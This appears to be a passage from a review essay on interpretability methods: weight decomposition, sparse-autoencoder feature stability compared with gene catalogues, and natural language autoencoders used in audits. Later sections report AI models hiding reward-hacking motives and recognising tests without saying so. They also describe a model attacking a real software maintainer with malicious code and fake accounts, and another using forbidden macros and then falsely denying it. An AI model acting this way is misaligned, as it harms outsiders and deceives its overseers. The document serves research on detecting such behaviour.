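The small graph is easy to read and has two routes. One carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the network's last layer. Ablating the final piece of this route in the original model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other route detects the verb and raises the probability of a pronoun.

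However, these six subcomponents predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, a sign that they leave out whatever the model does to weigh "her" against other words. An adversary can exploit the omission and make the prediction vanish. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much earlier work on circuits has the same flaw, because it tested circuits with everything else switched off and never with an adversary. The larger graph holds up better, but they describe only its main routes and don't claim to understand the rest.

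For "The prince lost", the adversarial search found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the first graph. The small graph for this sentence also has six subcomponents. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it defaults to male pronouns.

### Editing a matrix by hand

If the description of a subcomponent is correct, changing the subcomponent should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Most colons don't begin emoticons, so they needed a more specific trigger than the colon. The third network layer has six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. The researchers took one of them, kept its reading list, and replaced its writing list with the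 direction that makes "o" more likely.

The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. The researchers also trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the same matrix, to do the same job. An adapter trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit on nearby tokens but larger ones on text in general. One trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects on both. The researchers say they picked emoticons because the model had subcomponents devoted to them, so the result shows that such an edit is possible but not that it usually works. Manual editing could be most useful where labelled examples are scarce.

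### Objections to the method

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a model with 67 million weights is tiny, and think that better adversaries and a better importance network would help with larger ones. They also suggest decomposing a model only for a particular kind of text, which might take much less compute. That would be enough for someone who wants to know how a model handles medical questions, but it would miss subcomponents that matter only for other kinds of text.

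Large models may also not be sparse enough for VPD, which assumes that a network needs only a small share of its machinery for any one input. The researchers reply that no method could divide a network without this property into separate functional parts, and they cite earlier evidence that networks leave many of their weights unused on a given input. Their own result of 2.1% fits the assumption. But the subcomponents in that 2.1% recover only the performance the model had after 12% of its training, so either VPD misses some important pieces or much of the model's skill comes from many small contributions. In the second case, a short description will always leave a lot out. The researchers propose replacing the nearly yes-or-no importances with a sliding scale, so that a reader could choose between a short description and an accurate one.

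The pieces may also depend partly on the training objective. Nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is, and Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that their penalties are the best ones. They argue that VPD assumes less than transcoders do, because a transcoder can learn computations that the original network could not perform, while any combination of VPD's pieces is a set of weights that the network could have had. This is an advantage, but many different splits of a matrix meet that condition, including the one in the small example above. The importances also depend on data, since the second network learns them from a particular collection of text.

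### Describing single weights

Because a decomposition might reflect its own objective, one alternative is to study individual weights without decomposing them. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined transformers that other researchers had trained with 98 or 99% of their weights fixed at zero, and asked whether a short description could specify when each remaining weight matters.

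Their program sets one weight to zero, finds the tokens where the predictions change most, and has a language model write short Python functions that pick out such tokens. It then tests each function by restoring the weight only where the function applies, and then only where it doesn't. For example, suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the function applies leaves a rise of 1 unit, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 9.5 units, that recovers only 5%. The score is the lower of 90% and 100% − 5%, which is 90%. A weight needs a score of 75% to pass, and a function that applies to more than half of all tokens fails automatically.

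| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on new text | Pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract reports that 12 to 31% of weights in sparse models can be described, but the table shows how much this share depends on how strict the test is. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions also changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points. The order of the four models stayed the same throughout. Scores were also more reliable in the sparse models, where 85 to 90% of the variation between weights persisted across new samples of text, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m.

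One neuron in the stories model has a high activation for verbs such as "whispered" and "announced", so it looks like a detector of speech verbs. Of its 20 most influential input weights, six raise the activation for speech verbs, but three lower it for verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. The activation is the sum of all these effects, so it doesn't show them separately as the weights do. However, not all of these descriptions pass the 75% test.

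A description of this kind specifies when a weight matters but not what it computes. The functions also use only nearby tokens, so a weight whose role depends on meaning counts as a failure even if a person could easily describe that role.

### Two sparse matrices in place of a dense one

Sparse models are expensive. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, cite an estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Their alternative starts from an ordinary trained model and replaces a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones, A and B. For activations h, it minimises the average of

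‖hW − hAB‖²

while limiting the number of nonzero entries in A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one piece, as in VPD, but one that reads from only a few inputs and writes to only a few outputs. There is no importance network. The researchers rank the pieces afterwards for a given task, such as choosing the right pronoun, and test whether the top ones are enough to perform it and whether performance falls without them.

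Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and found that the task needed fewer connections than with transcoders or a modified VPD. Fitting the pieces took less than 1% as much data. VPD with its original objective never reproduced the model well enough to be compared, though Bushnaq and colleagues did not design it for a single matrix. Counting connections favours a method built to have few of them, but Yan and colleagues also report that their circuits needed fewer pieces.

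The largest model in their tests, Qwen3.5-27B, has 27 billion weights, about 400 times as many as the model that VPD decomposed, but they replaced only one of its matrices. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 Small, where small errors built up until the nonzero entries were retrained. The method also doesn't show whether the pieces are the network's own, because a different starting point, data sample or limit on nonzero entries can produce different pieces.

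Yan and colleagues also fitted A and B to the weights alone, without activations. With the number of nonzero entries limited to a quarter of the original, this version reproduced the matrix with a relative error of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version that used activations. Yet the version with activations predicted text better. Its few nonzero entries were fitted mainly to the directions that activations usually take, whereas the other version was fitted to all directions equally, and a weight matrix doesn't show which directions the network uses most.

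## Identifying and naming the parts: genes and learned features

Yan and colleagues found that splitting the same weight matrix from a different starting point can produce different pieces. A gene stays the same when another laboratory sequences it, which has let biologists build a shared system of names and catalogues. Interpretability researchers don't yet have such a system.

### How biologists keep track of genes

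The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) gives each human gene a symbol, a descriptive name and an identification number. By September 2025 it had named 19,294 protein-coding genes, as Seal, Braschi and colleagues (2025) report in *Genenames.org*. The committee sometimes changes a misleading symbol, such as BVES, short for "blood vessel epicardial substance", which belonged to a gene that is not specifically active in blood vessels. It renamed the gene POPDC1 but kept its number, HGNC:1152, so a database that stores the number still points to the right gene. According to *The importance of being the HGNC*, the number changes only if biologists substantially revise the gene itself, by merging or splitting it.

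Mismatched names can spoil an analysis. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) ran a dataset of immune cells through a model that expects 8,000 genes. Only 3,896 matched because the dataset and the model named genes differently.

Biologists record what genes do in catalogues such as the Gene Ontology. Its 39,906 terms describe what a gene's product does, where in the cell it acts, and which larger process it contributes to. Curators link genes to terms and note the evidence for each link. Databases such as KEGG and Reactome list the genes in particular pathways, which are chains of reactions or signals. If one laboratory finds a change in the gene CDK1 and another finds a change in AURKB, the catalogues show that both genes are involved in cell division.

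### A small enrichment test

An enrichment test asks whether a list of genes contains more members of a pathway than chance would explain. Suppose an experiment measures 20 genes, of which 5 belong to a DNA-repair pathway, and 3 of the 4 genes that respond most strongly are among those 5. Four genes picked at random would include one from the pathway on average. If N genes include K from the pathway, the probability that a random list of n genes contains exactly k of them is

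P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the hypergeometric formula, and here it gives

P(3) = 10 × 15/4,845 = 0.031

P(4) = 5 × 1/4,845 = 0.001

so chance would produce three or more about 3.2% of the time.

The answer depends on which genes count as available. If a biologist also counts 20 genes that the experiment could not have detected, none of them in the pathway, the probability drops to 0.4% although the experiment has found nothing new. The number of tests matters too. The Gene Ontology has 25,699 terms for biological processes alone, and a random list of genes tested against all of them could pass a 5% threshold for well over a thousand terms by chance. Biologists therefore correct for this, often with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that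 pass.

The catalogues also have gaps and biases. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, report that their reviewed annotations cover 84% of human protein-coding genes, but only 47% have an entry for all three aspects of function. One gene product can have several functions in different parts of the cell, so knowing that a gene belongs to a pathway doesn't show what it was doing in a particular sample. The curators retired 4,173 terms in three years, and the same gene list can give different results with different releases. Kendiukhov (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* that biologists tend to study genes that are already well known, which distorts interaction databases. Enrichment tests will therefore find a well-studied pathway more easily than an obscure one.

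### Exact addresses but no list of parts

Every neuron and weight in a network has an exact address, such as neuron 300 in the seventh layer. Within one model, this address is as reliable as a gene's HGNC number, but it means little in another model, and it doesn't identify a meaningful unit. Researchers have to infer such units, as rank-one subcomponents of the weights or, more commonly, as sparse autoencoder features.

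The number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends partly on how many it is allowed to learn. Suppose two neurons have the activations (1, 0.2) at full stops and (1, −0.2) at commas, and that only one feature may be active at a time. An autoencoder allowed one feature would learn the direction (1, 0), a general punctuation feature, with a squared error of 0.04 for each mark. If allowed two, it would learn one feature for full stops and one for commas, with no error, which is called feature splitting. The network is the same in both cases and may not treat the two marks differently. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that features change with the size of the dictionary (the number of features allowed) and argued that they are not canonical units.

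Features also depend on the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one component of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same activations from GPT-2. A feature counted as reappearing if another autoencoder had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and relatively few were in between, so the average doesn't describe a typical feature. The gap between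 75% and Paulo and Belrose's 30% may come from the different models and dictionary sizes.

Removing the stable features damaged the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. But the unstable features together covered much the same region of activation space in each run, even though their individual directions differed, so they weren't just noise. For example, one autoencoder might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). The last direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of the others, so it would count as a new feature, although combining the first three reproduces it exactly.

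The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its training data. Claye and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same models' activations for two collections of immune cells, and the features only partly matched. Matched features often shared only a few of their ten most important genes. One pair shared none, but the genes came from the same family, so a biologist would probably have given both features the same name. In language models, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that features were more stable across seeds when they trained the autoencoder on text that the model itself had generated.

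### Labels and their scores

An autoencoder can have 16,384 features, too many to label by hand for every autoencoder, so researchers usually show a language model texts in which a feature is active and ask it to describe what the texts have in common. To score the description, they give a model new texts and ask it to predict, from the description alone, which ones activate the feature. If it classifies 8 of 10 texts correctly, the detection score is 80%. Some newer methods don't use a dictionary of features and instead describe a whole activation in words.

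A poor label can still get a high score. Suppose a feature responds to the names of rivers and the label is "geography". If the texts that don't activate it are all recipes, the label will score 100%. Including texts about mountains would show that the label is too broad.

In the GPT-2 experiments, stable features had 4.5 times as many perfect scores as unstable ones. Labels for stable features more often described phrases or broader meanings, and only 11% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 39% of labels for unstable features. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. However, Heap and colleagues (2025) got plausible labels even for features from untrained transformers with random weights. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence unless researchers run the same procedure on an untrained network for comparison.

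### Checking features against known biology

*Single-cell foundation models* might provide a better test of interpretability methods than language models, which have no official list of the concepts they ought to contain. Developers train these networks on RNA measurements from millions of individual cells, much as they train language models on text. The argument for using them is that decades of molecular biology supply a ground truth, since researchers can compare a learned feature with pathway databases and with experiments in which biologists disabled particular genes.

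Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of two single-cell foundation models, Geneformer and scGPT. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest activations and tested them for enrichment against five databases. At least one database annotation was significantly enriched for 52% of the 82,525 Geneformer features and 31% of the 24,527 scGPT features.

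These percentages should be compared with a baseline. In *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, which examines another model, about 64% of autoencoder features got a label, but so did about 34% of the raw activations. A larger dictionary can also match more biology simply because it has more features. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) addresses this by sorting every model's features into the same number of groups before comparing them.

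Features matched gene regulation much less well than they matched pathways. Transcription factors are proteins that turn other genes up or down. Kendiukhov used measurements from cells in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time, including 48 transcription factors. Of the 100 suppressed genes tested, 92 changed at least one Geneformer feature, but the changed features matched a transcription factor's known targets in only 3 of the 48 cases. With autoencoders trained on cells from several tissues, the number rose to 5, none of them among the original 3. Kendiukhov attributes the poor match to Geneformer rather than the autoencoders, although the database used for the test also lists only a fraction of the true targets.

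### Tracing links between features

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (March 2026), Kendiukhov tested how features affect each other by ablating one at a time in 200 cells and measuring the change in every feature in later network layers. Kendiukhov counted an effect as a causal link if it averaged more than half a standard deviation and had the same direction in more than 70% of the cells. In Geneformer, ablating 120 features revealed 52,116 such links.

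Kendiukhov then compared the targets of these links with the targets of co-activation links, which connect features that tend to be active together. Between 91 and 95% of the causal targets were also co-activation targets. The paper takes this as validation of both methods, and if it were, cheap statistics could replace many slow ablations. But nearly every feature is a co-activation target. Dividing the number of co-activation targets by the number of features in use, which the earlier feature atlas reports, gives the overlap to expect if the causal targets were a random selection:

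| Network layers | Observed overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.7% | 91.8% |

The overlap is about what would be expected by chance. The two sets of links also share no starting features, so the comparison does not test whether the methods agree on any particular link.

Kendiukhov also measured biological coherence, the share of links whose two ends have a database term in common. He replaced autoencoders trained on a single leukaemia cell line with ones trained on that line plus immune, kidney and lung cells. With the model and input cells unchanged, coherence rose from 52.9% to 68.8%. Changing the input cells as well gave 68.5%. The choice of autoencoder may therefore strongly affect how coherent a network looks.

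The size of this effect is uncertain. The original autoencoders covered all 18 network layers and the new ones only 4, so the two percentages describe different sets of links. The scGPT autoencoders also used cells from several tissues, yet their coherence was only 53.0%. The paper doesn't calculate how often linked features would share a term by chance. This could happen often, because Kendiukhov deliberately ablated features with many labels. If an ablated feature had 150 of 3,000 possible terms and its target had 8, about the average for labelled features, the two would share at least one term about a third of the time if terms were distributed at random.

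Kendiukhov found 1,142 pairs of linked biological processes that occurred in both models, Geneformer and scGPT, compared with about 107 when the labels were shuffled. However, the links were little help in predicting the effects of single genes. When biologists suppressed a gene, the links correctly predicted whether another gene's RNA would go up or down 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

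### What a match with biology proves

Pathway databases describe cells, so they provide a ground truth for what a model should have learned, but not for what it did learn. A feature can match a real pathway that the model never uses. If the model has learned the wrong biology, an accurate description of what it learned will match no database. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) stress in *From Observation to Insight* that interpretability explains the model, not the world. They cite networks that accurately predicted the paths of planets without learning Newton's laws.

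Researchers can trace a model's predictions back to its inputs to test whether it uses what it represents. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to models identifying cell types. The genes that contributed most to the models' answers included many known markers of those types, far more than ranking genes by RNA level would have found. This is better evidence than a label because it identifies the genes that contributed to a particular answer.

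They also trained a model on simulated cells with 128 genes, for which they knew every regulatory link. To imitate biologists' incomplete knowledge, they looked only at the six genes that responded most to each intervention and tested whether their method could pick out the ones under direct control. The method did much better than chance when compared with randomly chosen targets, but no better than chance when compared with rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. It had found genes that respond strongly in general, not the direct targets of a particular gene. An enrichment test with the wrong background has a similar weakness. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) also reports patterns that are highly significant under one control but not significant under a stricter one.

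### What a shared catalogue would need

A catalogue of network features could keep numbers separate from names, as the HGNC does. Each entry would have a permanent number tied to the exact model version, network layer, autoencoder and direction, and researchers could improve the label without changing the number. The entry should also record how often the feature reappears with other seeds, how its label scored, and whether the evidence comes from observing the feature or from ablating it. Where individual features are unstable, the catalogue could list the region they share. Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that an autoencoder built from the most reproducible features of several runs can reconstruct activations almost as well as an ordinary one, so requiring stability need not reduce accuracy much.

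The catalogue should include features without labels. When Kendiukhov traced the links of 4,065 features in one layer of Geneformer, 8 of the 20 with the most links (40%) had no label. This is slightly below the 46% of all features that lacked one, so highly connected features aren't especially likely to be unlabelled, but a catalogue limited to labelled features would leave many of them out.

Matching features across different models would be harder. The HGNC's website combines predictions from 12 sources about which genes in 19 other species correspond to human ones. Biologists can match genes by their descent from a common ancestor, but independently trained networks have no common ancestor. Researchers would instead have to compare how features respond to the same inputs in both models, or train a crosscoder on both models, and then check whether ablating the matched features has similar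 effects.

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* calls consistency across models the strongest test of biological reality, though models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. In Kendiukhov's test on suppressed genes, links found in both Geneformer and scGPT predicted the direction of change correctly 57.3% of the time, barely better than the 56.4% for all links.

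## Behaviour as the outcome, and when activations disagree with it

Naming a network's parts is useful only if they help explain something, usually the network's behaviour. In biology, the thing to be explained is often a phenotype, which genes alone don't determine. For example, children with the inherited disease phenylketonuria can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most dietary protein. On an ordinary diet they develop severe brain damage, but on a diet low in phenylalanine they develop almost normally.

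Behaviour depends on both the weights and the inputs, so "Does this model give dangerous advice?" has no answer until someone specifies the prompts. Researchers can run the same weights on many prompts, but they can't try every possible one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens.

### What a sample of prompts can miss

Suppose a model gives a harmful response to 1 in 100,000 of the prompts that people send it. The probability that n randomly chosen prompts include at least one of these is

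1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

| Random tests | Chance of seeing the harmful response at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

If a model responded harmfully to 1 in 100,000 prompts, a researcher who ran 10,000 tests would most likely see no harmful responses. At 10 million prompts a day, the model would give about 100 harmful responses a day. With 95% confidence, the clean test result rules out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate.

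The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the trigger is a password a saboteur chose, random prompts will almost never contain it. If the model behaves differently because it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't help. Activations might reveal this recognition even when the output doesn't, if researchers can interpret them.

### Turning activations into text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a method for describing activations in words. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) starts with three copies of a language model. The *target* stays unchanged and supplies the activations at one token in one layer. The *verbaliser* receives a fixed instruction to describe these activations,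 which are inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* predicts the original activations from this text alone.

If h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the share of variance explained, which they calculate as in MOFA, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

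The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to smaller errors. If one description of an activation leads to a squared error of 0.2 and another to 0.5, the verbaliser becomes more likely to write the first.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore began with ordinary supervised training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read texts cut off at random points and list what a language model would need to keep track of to continue. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. This brought the share of variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised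 it to 0.6–0.8.

### Whether good reconstruction makes the text true

Suppose the verbaliser writes "the text mentions King Jungjong" whenever the activations indicate Korean dynastic history, and the reconstructor has learned to turn that sentence into the direction for Korean dynastic history. The reconstruction will be good whether or not the text mentions the king. Real NLAs make similar mistakes. One description of a passage about Korean historical records referred to a particular chronicle that the passage never named.

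A description that reconstructs the activations well carries information about them, but some of its sentences can still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the input were common, and that the rate of these claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. If reconstruction were a good measure of truth, the rate should have fallen.

The researchers also checked whether the verbaliser was using a hidden code, passing information through its choice of words instead of their meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a hidden code. However, this test can't detect the mistake about the king, because a false claim stays false when it is paraphrased or translated. The researchers also deleted single claims, which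 is a more relevant test. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

Descriptions were more often right about the theme of a text than about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the input, which they could check against the text. Claims that the model is planning or suspects something can't be checked this way. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may also infer things that the activations don't contain, which a sparse autoencoder has much less capacity to do.

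Changing a description and observing the effect gives better evidence. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese throughout the description. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activations, a technique called *steering*. About half the time, the model switched its rhyme to "mouse" or "house". The description therefore reflected something that influenced the next line, although the edited completions were sometimes odd.

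### Audits with and without the tool

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the prompt's one obvious cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

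They also ran a more formal test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Earlier researchers had trained it on documents about an invented study, which listed 52 biases of the automated graders used in training, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. These researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent, another Claude model, had to find the common motive behind its odd habits.

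According to Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA did not help them find significantly more of the individual habits. When they could search the collection of text that contained the invented study, plain searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

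The choice of network layer also mattered, since an NLA for a later layer produced descriptions that mentioned individual biases but not the motive that linked them. And because the verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, its weights contained some knowledge of the invented study. An auditor can use a correct description wherever it came from, but the audit is weaker evidence that the activations under study contained the knowledge.

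An NLA may also miss the password-like triggers that random tests miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger in words, even when other methods can detect the trigger in its activations. An NLA also generates about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so applying it to every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

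### When a model recognises a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model blackmails an engineer after learning that the engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

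Researchers say a model has *evaluation awareness* when it represents its situation as a test. Anthropic reports signs of it in NLA descriptions for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. In a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned being tested. In real conversations on claude.ai, it was less than 1%.

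These percentages depend on how the researchers count. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. If the tokens were independent, a reference at 0.6% of them would be enough to flag 26% of transcripts. Because the figure for real use is low, the 26% isn't just random noise, but it also isn't the probability that the model assigns to being in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

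The verbaliser might also recognise a benchmark that the target model treats as ordinary work. One phrase counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format". If the activations represent only a bug report in a certain layout, the verbaliser could guess that such reports come from SWE-bench, and the reconstructor could turn the word "SWE-bench" back into the layout. The reconstruction would be good even if the target model did not associate that layout with SWE-bench.

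The researchers tried to rule this out by rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, which should have made the model less likely to suspect a test. For instance, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a chat message from someone in a laboratory. The model's measured awareness of being tested stayed the same or fell in all 11, though several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. This is only moderate support, because the rewriting also removed the layout from which a verbaliser could have guessed that the prompt was a test.

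They also steered the model using the difference in activations between prompts that announced a test and similar prompts that didn't. On all six evaluations in this experiment, steering towards the announcement raised measured awareness and steering away lowered it. The NLA can therefore detect this difference when it is present, and this experiment is better evidence of that than the rewritten prompts are.

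The NLA measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. Responses were thousands of tokens long, so the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to that passage did not mention a test.

### What this does to behavioural evidence

Suppose a model never takes a harmful action in runs it classifies as tests, but takes one in 5% of all other runs. If it correctly classifies 80% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 1%. If it misclassifies 1% of real use as tests, the rate in use will be almost 5%. Running more tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in use.

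Medical researchers have a similar problem, often called the Hawthorne effect, when people change their behaviour because they know someone is observing them. Patients in a drug trial may take their tablets more regularly than they would outside it. The control group also knows about the observation, so comparing the groups removes much of the effect. But the comparison doesn't correct the share of patients who take every tablet, which may be lower outside the trial.

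A safety test's estimate of how often a model misbehaves is like that second figure. Comparing two models doesn't solve the problem either, unless both recognise tests equally often. However, researchers can test a model without telling it, whereas trial participants have to give informed consent. Researchers can also steer a model's activations away from the representation of a test, which has no counterpart in a drug trial.

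### The July 2026 incident and its replay

Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

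During the attack, the model's text referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. Models on long tasks periodically replace their working history with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary of the work up to just before the model submitted the code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so nothing could reach the actual internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

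With about four added facts about the victim, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. The added facts did not lower the rate at which it attacked, and with all 16 it continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. The researchers then added a direct instruction, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues compared two kinds of behaviour here, an answer and an action, and did not read the activations. The answers show that the model could work out from the summary that the attack would do harm, but they don't show that it knew this while attacking. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that asking a model afterwards whether it was in a test lets it draw conclusions that it may not have drawn before.

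The models' written reasoning is consistent with both possibilities. Depending on the model, 11 to 57% of the replay runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The size of the disagreement also depended on how the question was worded. Six of seven models often said yes when the researchers asked whether attacking would harm a real person, in situations where they attacked, but the disagreement was clear for only three when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

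Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured a simulated maintainer, the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they didn't know enough about Anthropic's training process to test this.

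In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, evaluation awareness made progress hard to measure. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. However, the newer models recognised much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked. The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at recognising this kind of test.

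A model that believes its target is simulated may be more willing to attack it, so a test can also overstate the danger. But that belief can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four further cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told, incorrectly, that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. This seems right, since the model that attacked a real maintainer reasoned the same way.

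### Three explanations for a disagreement

When a gene has plenty of RNA but little protein, the cause may be measurement error or regulation. A disagreement between activations and behaviour can also have several causes. Suppose an NLA's description refers to a safety test, but the model behaves well and never mentions one. The description may be wrong. The activations may contain the information without later steps using it, as with the neuron that responded to accented letters but had no influence on the answer's language. Or the model may behave well because it recognises the test, without saying so.

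A second interpretability method can help to identify errors in the first. For example, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions required it to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. An attribution graph showed that the model had already calculated 491 while reading the problem, and that this result outweighed the tool's. Both methods suggest that the model registered the discrepancy late and did not plan to deceive anyone.

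What a model represents does sometimes seem to differ from what it does or says. During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a programming task that prohibited macros, a kind of shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, while the model's text contained no such reasoning.

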